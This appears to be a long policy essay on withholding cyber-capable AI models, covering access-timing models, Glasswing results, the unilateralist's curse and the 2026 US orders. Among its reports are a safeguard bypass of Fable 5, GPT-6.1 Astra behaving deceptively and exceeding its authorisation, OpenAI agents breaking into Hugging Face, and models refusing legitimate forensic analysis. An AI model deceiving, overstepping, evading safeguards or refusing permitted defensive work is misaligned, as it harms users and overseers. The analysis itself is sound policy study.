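If a group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Under restriction, adversaries can expect more time with the capability than defenders exactly when their rate, λS, is greater than the defenders' rate, λD. This still holds if later years of access count for less. At Commey's discount rate, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

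A developer may also want to know who would gain more from a release. Suppose that having the model is worth one unit of capability to either group. Release adds something only for those who would otherwise have no substitute, so the expected gain after one year is:

- for adversaries, e^(−0.95), or about 0.39 of a unit;
- for defenders, e^(−0.70), or about 0.50 of a unit.

In this example, release helps defenders more than adversaries because a larger share of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to each group separately.

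The advantage depends on how useful the model is to each side. In one example, Commey assumes it is worth 1.10 units to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders, which brings their gains closer together, at about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If the model were over 28% more useful to adversaries than to defenders, release would increase adversaries' capability more than defenders'.

Defenders can also find substitutes faster than adversaries. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at only 0.2. Release then adds 0.82 of a unit for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. This might describe a small criminal group facing large companies that can buy or build their own good tools.

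When a model refuses to help, a skilled defender can find a substitute, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so Hugging Face finished the analysis with its own copy of GLM-5.2.

A small hospital would find it much harder than a well-equipped organisation to run a large model from its published weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Someone without such equipment can download the weights but can't use them.

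### When a defender-first window works

Giving defenders an AI model early does not protect anyone until they have used it to find flaws, written patches and installed them. In Commey's model, early access gives defenders a real head start only if they finish this work before adversaries find a substitute for the AI model and before its public release.

Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that they finish around time *t* is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λSt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole window gives the chance of success:

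μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish first if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose λS is 0.95 and defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2 a year. Their chance of winning a race with no time limit is 2/2.95, or about 68%. In a six-month window, it is 0.68 × (1 − e^(−1.475)), or about 52%. In a three-month window, it is 0.68 × (1 − e^(−0.7375)), or about 35%.

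The table gives the chance of success for other cases, with λS still at 0.95. The last column uses the rate of 2.5 a year from Commey's main example.

| Length of window | Defenders need 12 months on average | 6 months | 4.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine weeks | 15% | 27% | 33% |
| Three months | 20% | 35% | 42% |
| Six months | 32% | 52% | 60% |
| One year | 44% | 64% | 70% |
| No end | 51% | 68% | 72% |

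Short windows fail mainly because defenders don't finish in time. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 2 a year instead of 0.95, the chance of success in nine weeks would fall only from 27% to 25%. If defenders took twice as long, it would fall to 15%. A developer planning a short window should therefore put much of its effort into helping defenders finish.

A longer window cannot make up for very slow defenders. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, the defenders' chance of success is about 11% whether the window lasts one year or forever.

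The nine-week row probably understates what Glasswing achieved, because some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and Fable's safeguards kept much of that model's hacking capability from the public after 9 June. Commey's window ends when open weights are released, but Anthropic kept its weights private.

### Why faster adversaries do not settle the choice

Commey denies that a developer should release a model whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, partly because people other than sophisticated adversaries might also misuse it.

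Casual misusers, such as a teenager who would attack a school's network if it were easy, are unlikely to steal weights or set up a foreign model. Restriction may stop them almost completely, in which case release gives them nearly the full unit of capability. In the example with equal usefulness, defenders gain 0.11 of a unit more than sophisticated adversaries after a year. If a unit does as much good in defenders' hands as harm in those adversaries' hands, casual misuse could cancel that advantage by doing only about 11% as much harm per unit as the adversaries do.

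Another reason for caution is that releasing open weights can cause irreversible loss, because nobody can recall them. Commey subtracts a separate penalty for this from the value of release. The penalty is much smaller for a model under controlled access, such as Fable.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few safeguards. Skilled users can remove an open model's safeguards, but the safeguards may still deter casual misusers. In his main example, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. He warns against treating this length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

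He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with few safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 32.3% of cases when he allowed a wider range of assumptions, and in 7.7% when he allowed a narrower one.

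If a hostile government already has an equally good model, a developer can justify withholding its own only on the grounds that doing so prevents casual misuse or irreversible loss.

### What the partners did with their head start

Anthropic said in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Anthropic model.

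Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic had a good reason to hide the details of unpatched flaws, and many maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing them. But Schneier was right that the number of flaws discovered is little evidence of how much safer people are.

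Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, counted the flaws recorded in public databases for each firm's products between October 2025 and September 2026. He compared 13 Glasswing firms (the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules barred from using its models. If the two groups' counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth among the Glasswing firms shows the effect of access.

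Disclosures by the Glasswing firms more than doubled relative to those by the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm each month, including both serious and minor ones. The number of flaws that firms said their own staff had found rose from about 4 a month to 32. Mosk found no significant difference in growth between the two groups before the partners got access, and no effect when he treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier.

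The size of the effect depends on the comparison group.

| Compared with | Months after launch | Rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | 6 | About 120% |
| 27 large or well-known Chinese technology firms | 6 | About 90% |
| 26 large firms outside China | 2 | About 40% |

The last estimate is only weakly significant. It covers just two months, ending in May, because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The effect grew over time, so two months may be too short to show most of it. But those firms could also use GPT-5.5, which Chinese firms could not, so the comparison with China may overstate what Mythos Preview added to other good tools.

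Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs, since firms fixed flaws reported through one large outside programme about as quickly as before. This does not contradict Schneier, because Mosk could measure only disclosed flaws. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, far fewer than the 10,000 that partners had found in the first weeks.

### Whether attacks became less common

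Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Mosk calls the result suggestive because only 13 firms had access and attackers exploit very few flaws.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit could have fallen without any drop in attacks. Suppose a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If it discloses another 1,200 that attackers never use, the share drops to about 0.6%, although attackers still exploit 14. Something like this seems to have happened. The number of exploited flaws did not change significantly relative to the large firms outside China, although the figures were too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

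Attackers do not seem to have used the extra flaws once they became public, which is still encouraging. The main benefit might also take longer to appear. Attackers had probably prepared most of their attacks between April and September before Glasswing began, and data from 2026 cannot show whether defenders have removed flaws that attackers would have found in 2027. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches.

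### Outside researchers

Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software did not get Mythos Preview, but firms that had it could now find many of the same flaws first. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who were credited in 2024 with finding a flaw. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software after the launch than researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China, and were no more likely to stop reporting flaws.

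This shift may have spread some of Glasswing's benefit to firms without access. But even researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' software reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and some of that decline may have begun before the launch. The Glasswing firms did not lose outside scrutiny, because outsiders as a whole reported roughly three times as many flaws to them as before, mostly due to newcomers.

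The developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, called the restriction "a reasonable trade-off" because it gave the partners extra time. People who use the partners' software benefit from their patches, so they can accept this trade-off more easily than people who maintain a product that no partner examined.

### The firms and countries left out

All the launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Chinese and Russian firms such as Huawei and Kaspersky could not join at any point, because Anthropic already refused to serve companies controlled from those countries. Mosk compares this to an export control set by a private company.

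The excluded firms did not necessarily become less secure. Chinese firms disclosed more flaws in their own products after the launch, and they could use Chinese AI models. They also benefited when Glasswing partners repaired Windows or Linux, which people use worldwide. But they missed the chance to make similar improvements to their own products, and they will be at a greater disadvantage if attackers get a comparable model before they do.

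The delay also harms people outside the excluded countries. Several of the Chinese firms make internet routers and cameras, and criminals exploit flaws in these to build large networks of infected devices. Neither a family in Brazil with a Chinese router nor a hospital that such a network attacks has a say in Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic has a serious reason for the exclusion. A firm that could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own software could also find them in other people's, and a government might compel it to do so. Chinese law requires firms to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, so the state could learn of a flaw before users had a patch.

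This reason counts against giving Chinese firms the model, but not against helping them repair their products. Anthropic already searches open-source software itself and reports the flaws it finds to volunteers who have never used Mythos. It could do the same for the most widely used routers, whoever makes them. The ministry would learn of those flaws too, so Anthropic would have to judge in each case whether users were likely to get the repair before they were attacked.

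## Who may decide to withhold, and under what checks

Anthropic alone decided who would get Claude Mythos Preview, but another developer with a similar model could have released its own to everyone. When each developer can act without the others' consent, the outcome depends on the one most willing to release.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even if everyone means well. Each person estimates how much good or harm an act would do, and each estimate contains some random error. If the act is harmful, one person who badly overestimates its value is enough to make it happen, and this becomes more likely as more people are able to do it. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the goods were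 worth.

Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would be harmful, and that each of five independent developers has a 16% chance of misjudging the release as good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 58%. With ten developers, the chance of release would be about 83%.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because one person who is too pessimistic can block an action, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. The table compares four ways of deciding, assuming that each developer is also 16% likely to misjudge a good release as harmful.

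| Who decides | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that nobody makes a good release |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five may release | 58% | 0.01% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

If a university, a funder, a journal and a government can each veto a paper, each additional reviewer makes it more likely that a useful paper will go unpublished. Reviewers who pool their judgements into one decision make fewer mistakes, both in blocking useful papers and in releasing harmful ones.

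The figures depend on the developers making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they will make the same mistake, and a vote will not correct it. They may also share a commercial motive to release, which the model leaves out.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasons, but they may not know who else has made the same discovery, or may still disagree after talking. Sometimes sharing the evidence is itself the disclosure they are worried about.

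People who cannot communicate with each other can still correct their own estimates. Someone who favours release should consider that their decision makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it, which suggests that their own estimate of the benefit is too high. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if the benefit they estimate is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. For an act as harmful as the one in the example, this rule cuts the chance that somebody does it from about 50% to 9%. If the act were as beneficial as that one is harmful, there would still be a 94% chance that somebody did it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly disputes the common belief that the unilateralist's curse affects all agents as such.

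Few people can make such corrections reliably, so a simpler remedy is for developers to go along with the group's judgment even if they still disagree with it. They could follow existing rules, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

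The most serious objection is that deference can keep people from learning what they ought to know. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to the documents presumably thought he should not, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and cites Bostrom and colleagues' own admission that the principle might not have improved history.

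If Daniel Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among the people with access to the Pentagon Papers, he might not have leaked them. "The Unilateralist's Curse" replies that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The paper also suggests that the imagined voters could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted Ellsberg to leak the papers.

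Widening the vote answers much of the objection, because the people who share a secret may also share an interest in hiding it. With AI, a vote only among developers able to build a dangerous model would probably favour release, because it would exclude the model's possible victims and those who thought it too dangerous to attempt. By Scanlon's distinction between reasons and means, the case for deferring to the group is stronger for a method of making a virus deadlier, which gives people a means of killing, than for the Pentagon Papers, which gave citizens reasons to oppose a war.

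### Researchers and their institutions

*Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) argues that researchers should not have the final say over withholding, although they learn of a dangerous finding first and usually understand the science best. Scientists need publications to advance their careers, journals profit from them, and neither can see the classified information that may show how likely an attack is. Only someone who thought scientific freedom was absolute would let authors and editors decide whether to publish a finding as dangerous as Miller and Selgelid's smallpox-like microbe.

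But regulators have the opposite bias. The public will blame them if they allow a paper that leads to an attack, but will rarely credit them for a cure that depended on a paper they let through. Unpredictable rulings could also discourage harmless research.

Evans and colleagues borrow two safeguards from free-speech law, one of which is the separation of powers. The regulator would be independent of politicians facing elections and staffed so that it had less reason to exaggerate. The US biosecurity board, whose advice on H5N1 was not binding, lacks this independence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) coordinates the board and also funds the kind of flu research it reviews. In 2014 the NIH dismissed the board's remaining original members as concern about the safety of such research was growing.

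The other safeguard is to demand a stronger justification for more intrusive measures. Suppressing a result might have to pass a test like the *strict scrutiny* that US courts apply when a law restricts speech because of its content:

- The restriction must serve a compelling interest, such as preventing a pandemic.
- It must cover no more than that interest requires.
- No less restrictive measure would work.

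A regulator refusing to fund an experiment could face a less strict test. Evans and colleagues would also let a regulator cite only dangers that all reasonable people recognise, such as mass killing. This would rule out cases like one in 2003, when officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress data on climate change.

These safeguards guard well against an overly powerful regulator, but in biology the regulator may be too weak. US policy largely protects unclassified basic research from restriction, and many of the rules do not cover privately funded work. Evans and colleagues argue that even leaky censorship could be worthwhile if a finding might lead to billions of deaths. They also suggest moving the most dangerous work into a few secure laboratories. Scientists there would lose some public credit, but could get better pay and equipment and work on problems they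 could not study elsewhere.

### Companies

A company knows more about its unreleased model than anyone else and can withhold it without asking permission. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and that it had reportedly behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor.

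OpenAI withheld the model because of malfunction in the model's own behaviour, not foreseen misuse. The decision still shows that a leading company will give up a planned launch for safety.

A company's decision to withhold an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is weaker evidence that companies will withhold models to prevent misuse. Customers who buy such an agent can complain or go to a competitor, so the company has a commercial reason to protect them. It has less commercial reason to protect the victims of misuse, who are often not its customers.

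OpenAI also set the standard that its model failed. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persist when a task gets difficult. Customers want both, and how to balance them is partly a commercial decision. People outside the company bear some of the risk but had no say in that decision.

### Governments

A government can bind every developer in its territory, and its intelligence services may know who is planning an attack. It also answers to voters, who include both possible victims of misuse and people who would benefit from a model. In June 2026 the US government intervened in two releases, once by order and once by request.

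The order against Anthropic followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Fable 5 came back 19 days later. The order was an unpublished letter, and the government published nothing about it in the Federal Register, its official journal, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

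Although strict scrutiny was designed for speech, it is a useful test of this order. Preventing cyberattacks is a compelling interest, but the order covered every use of the two models, including those unrelated to hacking, and every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. The government could first have asked Anthropic to block the particular technique.

A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If so, officials did try something milder first, though a few hours is very little time to settle a technical dispute. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had given the company only verbal evidence. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In an open letter, more than 100 cybersecurity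 leaders backed Anthropic's claim that other models could already do this. The signatories could not know whether the government held classified evidence of a greater danger.

Outsiders also could not rule out a worse motive for the export order. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the dispute went to court. The order may have had nothing to do with that dispute, but the government could have reduced the suspicion by publishing its reasons. Publishing reasons is one way to address the worry that officials will abuse a power to censor.

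The government also ended the restrictions through private negotiation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Another company could not tell from this how to avoid a similar order. According to Anadolu Agency's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Lutnick also said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, wording that a licensing authority would use.

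An order by one country also leaves developers elsewhere free to act. Four days into the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. That model was much worse at writing attacks than Mythos Preview, so its release did not make the US order pointless. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws can move the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, where the most permissive country decides for the rest.

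The government handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more gently. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch, the first such request to an American AI company before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages, but not to be limited to around 20 partners or to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

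Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said the model's strongest version was better at finding and repairing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. The company objected that making this kind of review permanent would keep the best tools from defenders and ordinary users.

The restriction lasted about two weeks. Because it came before the launch, no one lost a service they already relied on, and OpenAI could tell customers roughly how long they would wait. It was better than the order against Anthropic in these respects, but the government still did not publish how it chose the partners.

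President Trump had already signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a framework under which companies could let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A 30-day limit sensibly protects against endless delay, but secret criteria recreate the uncertainty that Evans and colleagues thought would discourage harmless research.

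### Who can check a withholder

Withholding evidence also makes it harder for others to judge whether withholding was right. One solution is to show the evidence to an independent evaluator who publishes only the conclusions. The evaluation group METR did something like this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. Using internal data from Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

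A company could have a good reason to withhold research that would help others build better models, since a faster race might leave every company less time for safety. But it would also want to hide such research from competitors for commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed to the decision. Building a better model is also not in itself misuse, and the public needs evidence about the pace of progress to decide how urgently to regulate AI.

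METR's access was still a real check, because at least one outside group saw evidence that readers could not. Such a check works best if the evaluator is free to say whether it agrees with each redaction and whether the hidden evidence would change a reader's conclusions. The evaluator's future access should also not depend on the company's goodwill.

Outside checks seem to be rare in AI safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small and Navaie assessed it alone, but even the upper estimate for the share of papers citing such a check was only 28%. Navaie proposes a ladder with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes over hazardous information. This would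 give a company that cannot publish everything options short of publishing nothing.

An evaluator who visits once may miss what a company later does with a withheld model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could enforce an international halt to some AI research, and two of the methods would also work for monitoring withheld models. Full-time auditors could work inside the company, as government inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Employees could also have a protected way to report wrongdoing. Both would increase the number of people who know the company's secrets, so auditors would need the same security checks as its staff.

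### Conditions for legitimate withholding

Critics of the June actions and writers on biosecurity have proposed conditions for withholding, five of which deserve testing: published reasons, outside review, an end date, a route of appeal, and access for vetted researchers. The more power the withholder has over other people, the stricter the conditions should be. For example, an appeals panel is needed when a government shuts down a service used by millions, but hardly when a scientist decides not to mention an idea.

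Publishing reasons is difficult when the reasons are themselves dangerous. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long dealt with this problem. Governments published how strong encryption had to be before the rules applied, but kept their methods of assessing it classified. They could similarly announce which hacking skills trigger a review of an AI model and keep the test questions secret. This would not work for every finding, because sometimes even naming the category reveals the idea. The June order did not raise that difficulty, since Anthropic publicly described the technique the same day.

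An outside reviewer should have no stake in the result and should see the same evidence as the withholder. If several reviewers each had a veto, one mistaken reviewer could block a good decision, which is a form of the unilateralist's curse, so they should vote or advise one decision-maker. They also have to be quick, because other developers may soon release similar models. GPT-5.5 appeared 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a six-month review might finish after the restriction had stopped protecting anyone.

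A withholder can set a date or an event that will end the withholding. The botulinum researchers planned to wait for a treatment, which Evans and colleagues regard as closer to a limit on when the work is published than to a ban on its content. But the researchers were wrong to think that no treatment existed, and they might have noticed sooner if they had also set a date to reconsider. A withholder should therefore name both an event and a date, and should have to justify any extension. Some findings, such as an easy recipe for a disease like smallpox, may never be safe to publish, and for these it is more honest to schedule regular reviews than to promise a publication date.

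An appeal has to go to someone other than the person who made the decision. *The Progressive* could argue its case before a judge in 1979, whereas Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department that had shut them down. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to pass a law, because a later administration could easily undo a process that rests on executive orders. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

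Officials can reasonably object that an appeal takes time while an attack may be hours away. A law could let them act immediately but make their order lapse after, say, 14 days unless an independent panel reviewed the evidence and confirmed the order. Under this rule, Fable's users would have waited at most two weeks for either the model or an independent decision. The law should also let people challenge a release, because the possible victims have as much at stake as the developer.

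Vetted researchers who are given access to withheld work can test the withholder's claims and preserve some of the work's benefits. They need to be independent, and partners chosen by a company or government may not be. For example, Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners to repair software rather than to judge whether it should withhold the model. After the June order, the government limited Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, which excluded trustworthy foreign researchers. A separate body with published criteria, like the one that controls the data on AI-designed proteins, could choose researchers more fairly.

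Each extra researcher with access also adds a risk. If 100 people have copies of a dangerous file and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. With ten people it is about 10%. Even ten may be too many for a finding that a single reader could use to kill millions. An AI developer can avoid handing out copies of a model's weights by running researchers' tests on its own servers, as Shevlane suggested.
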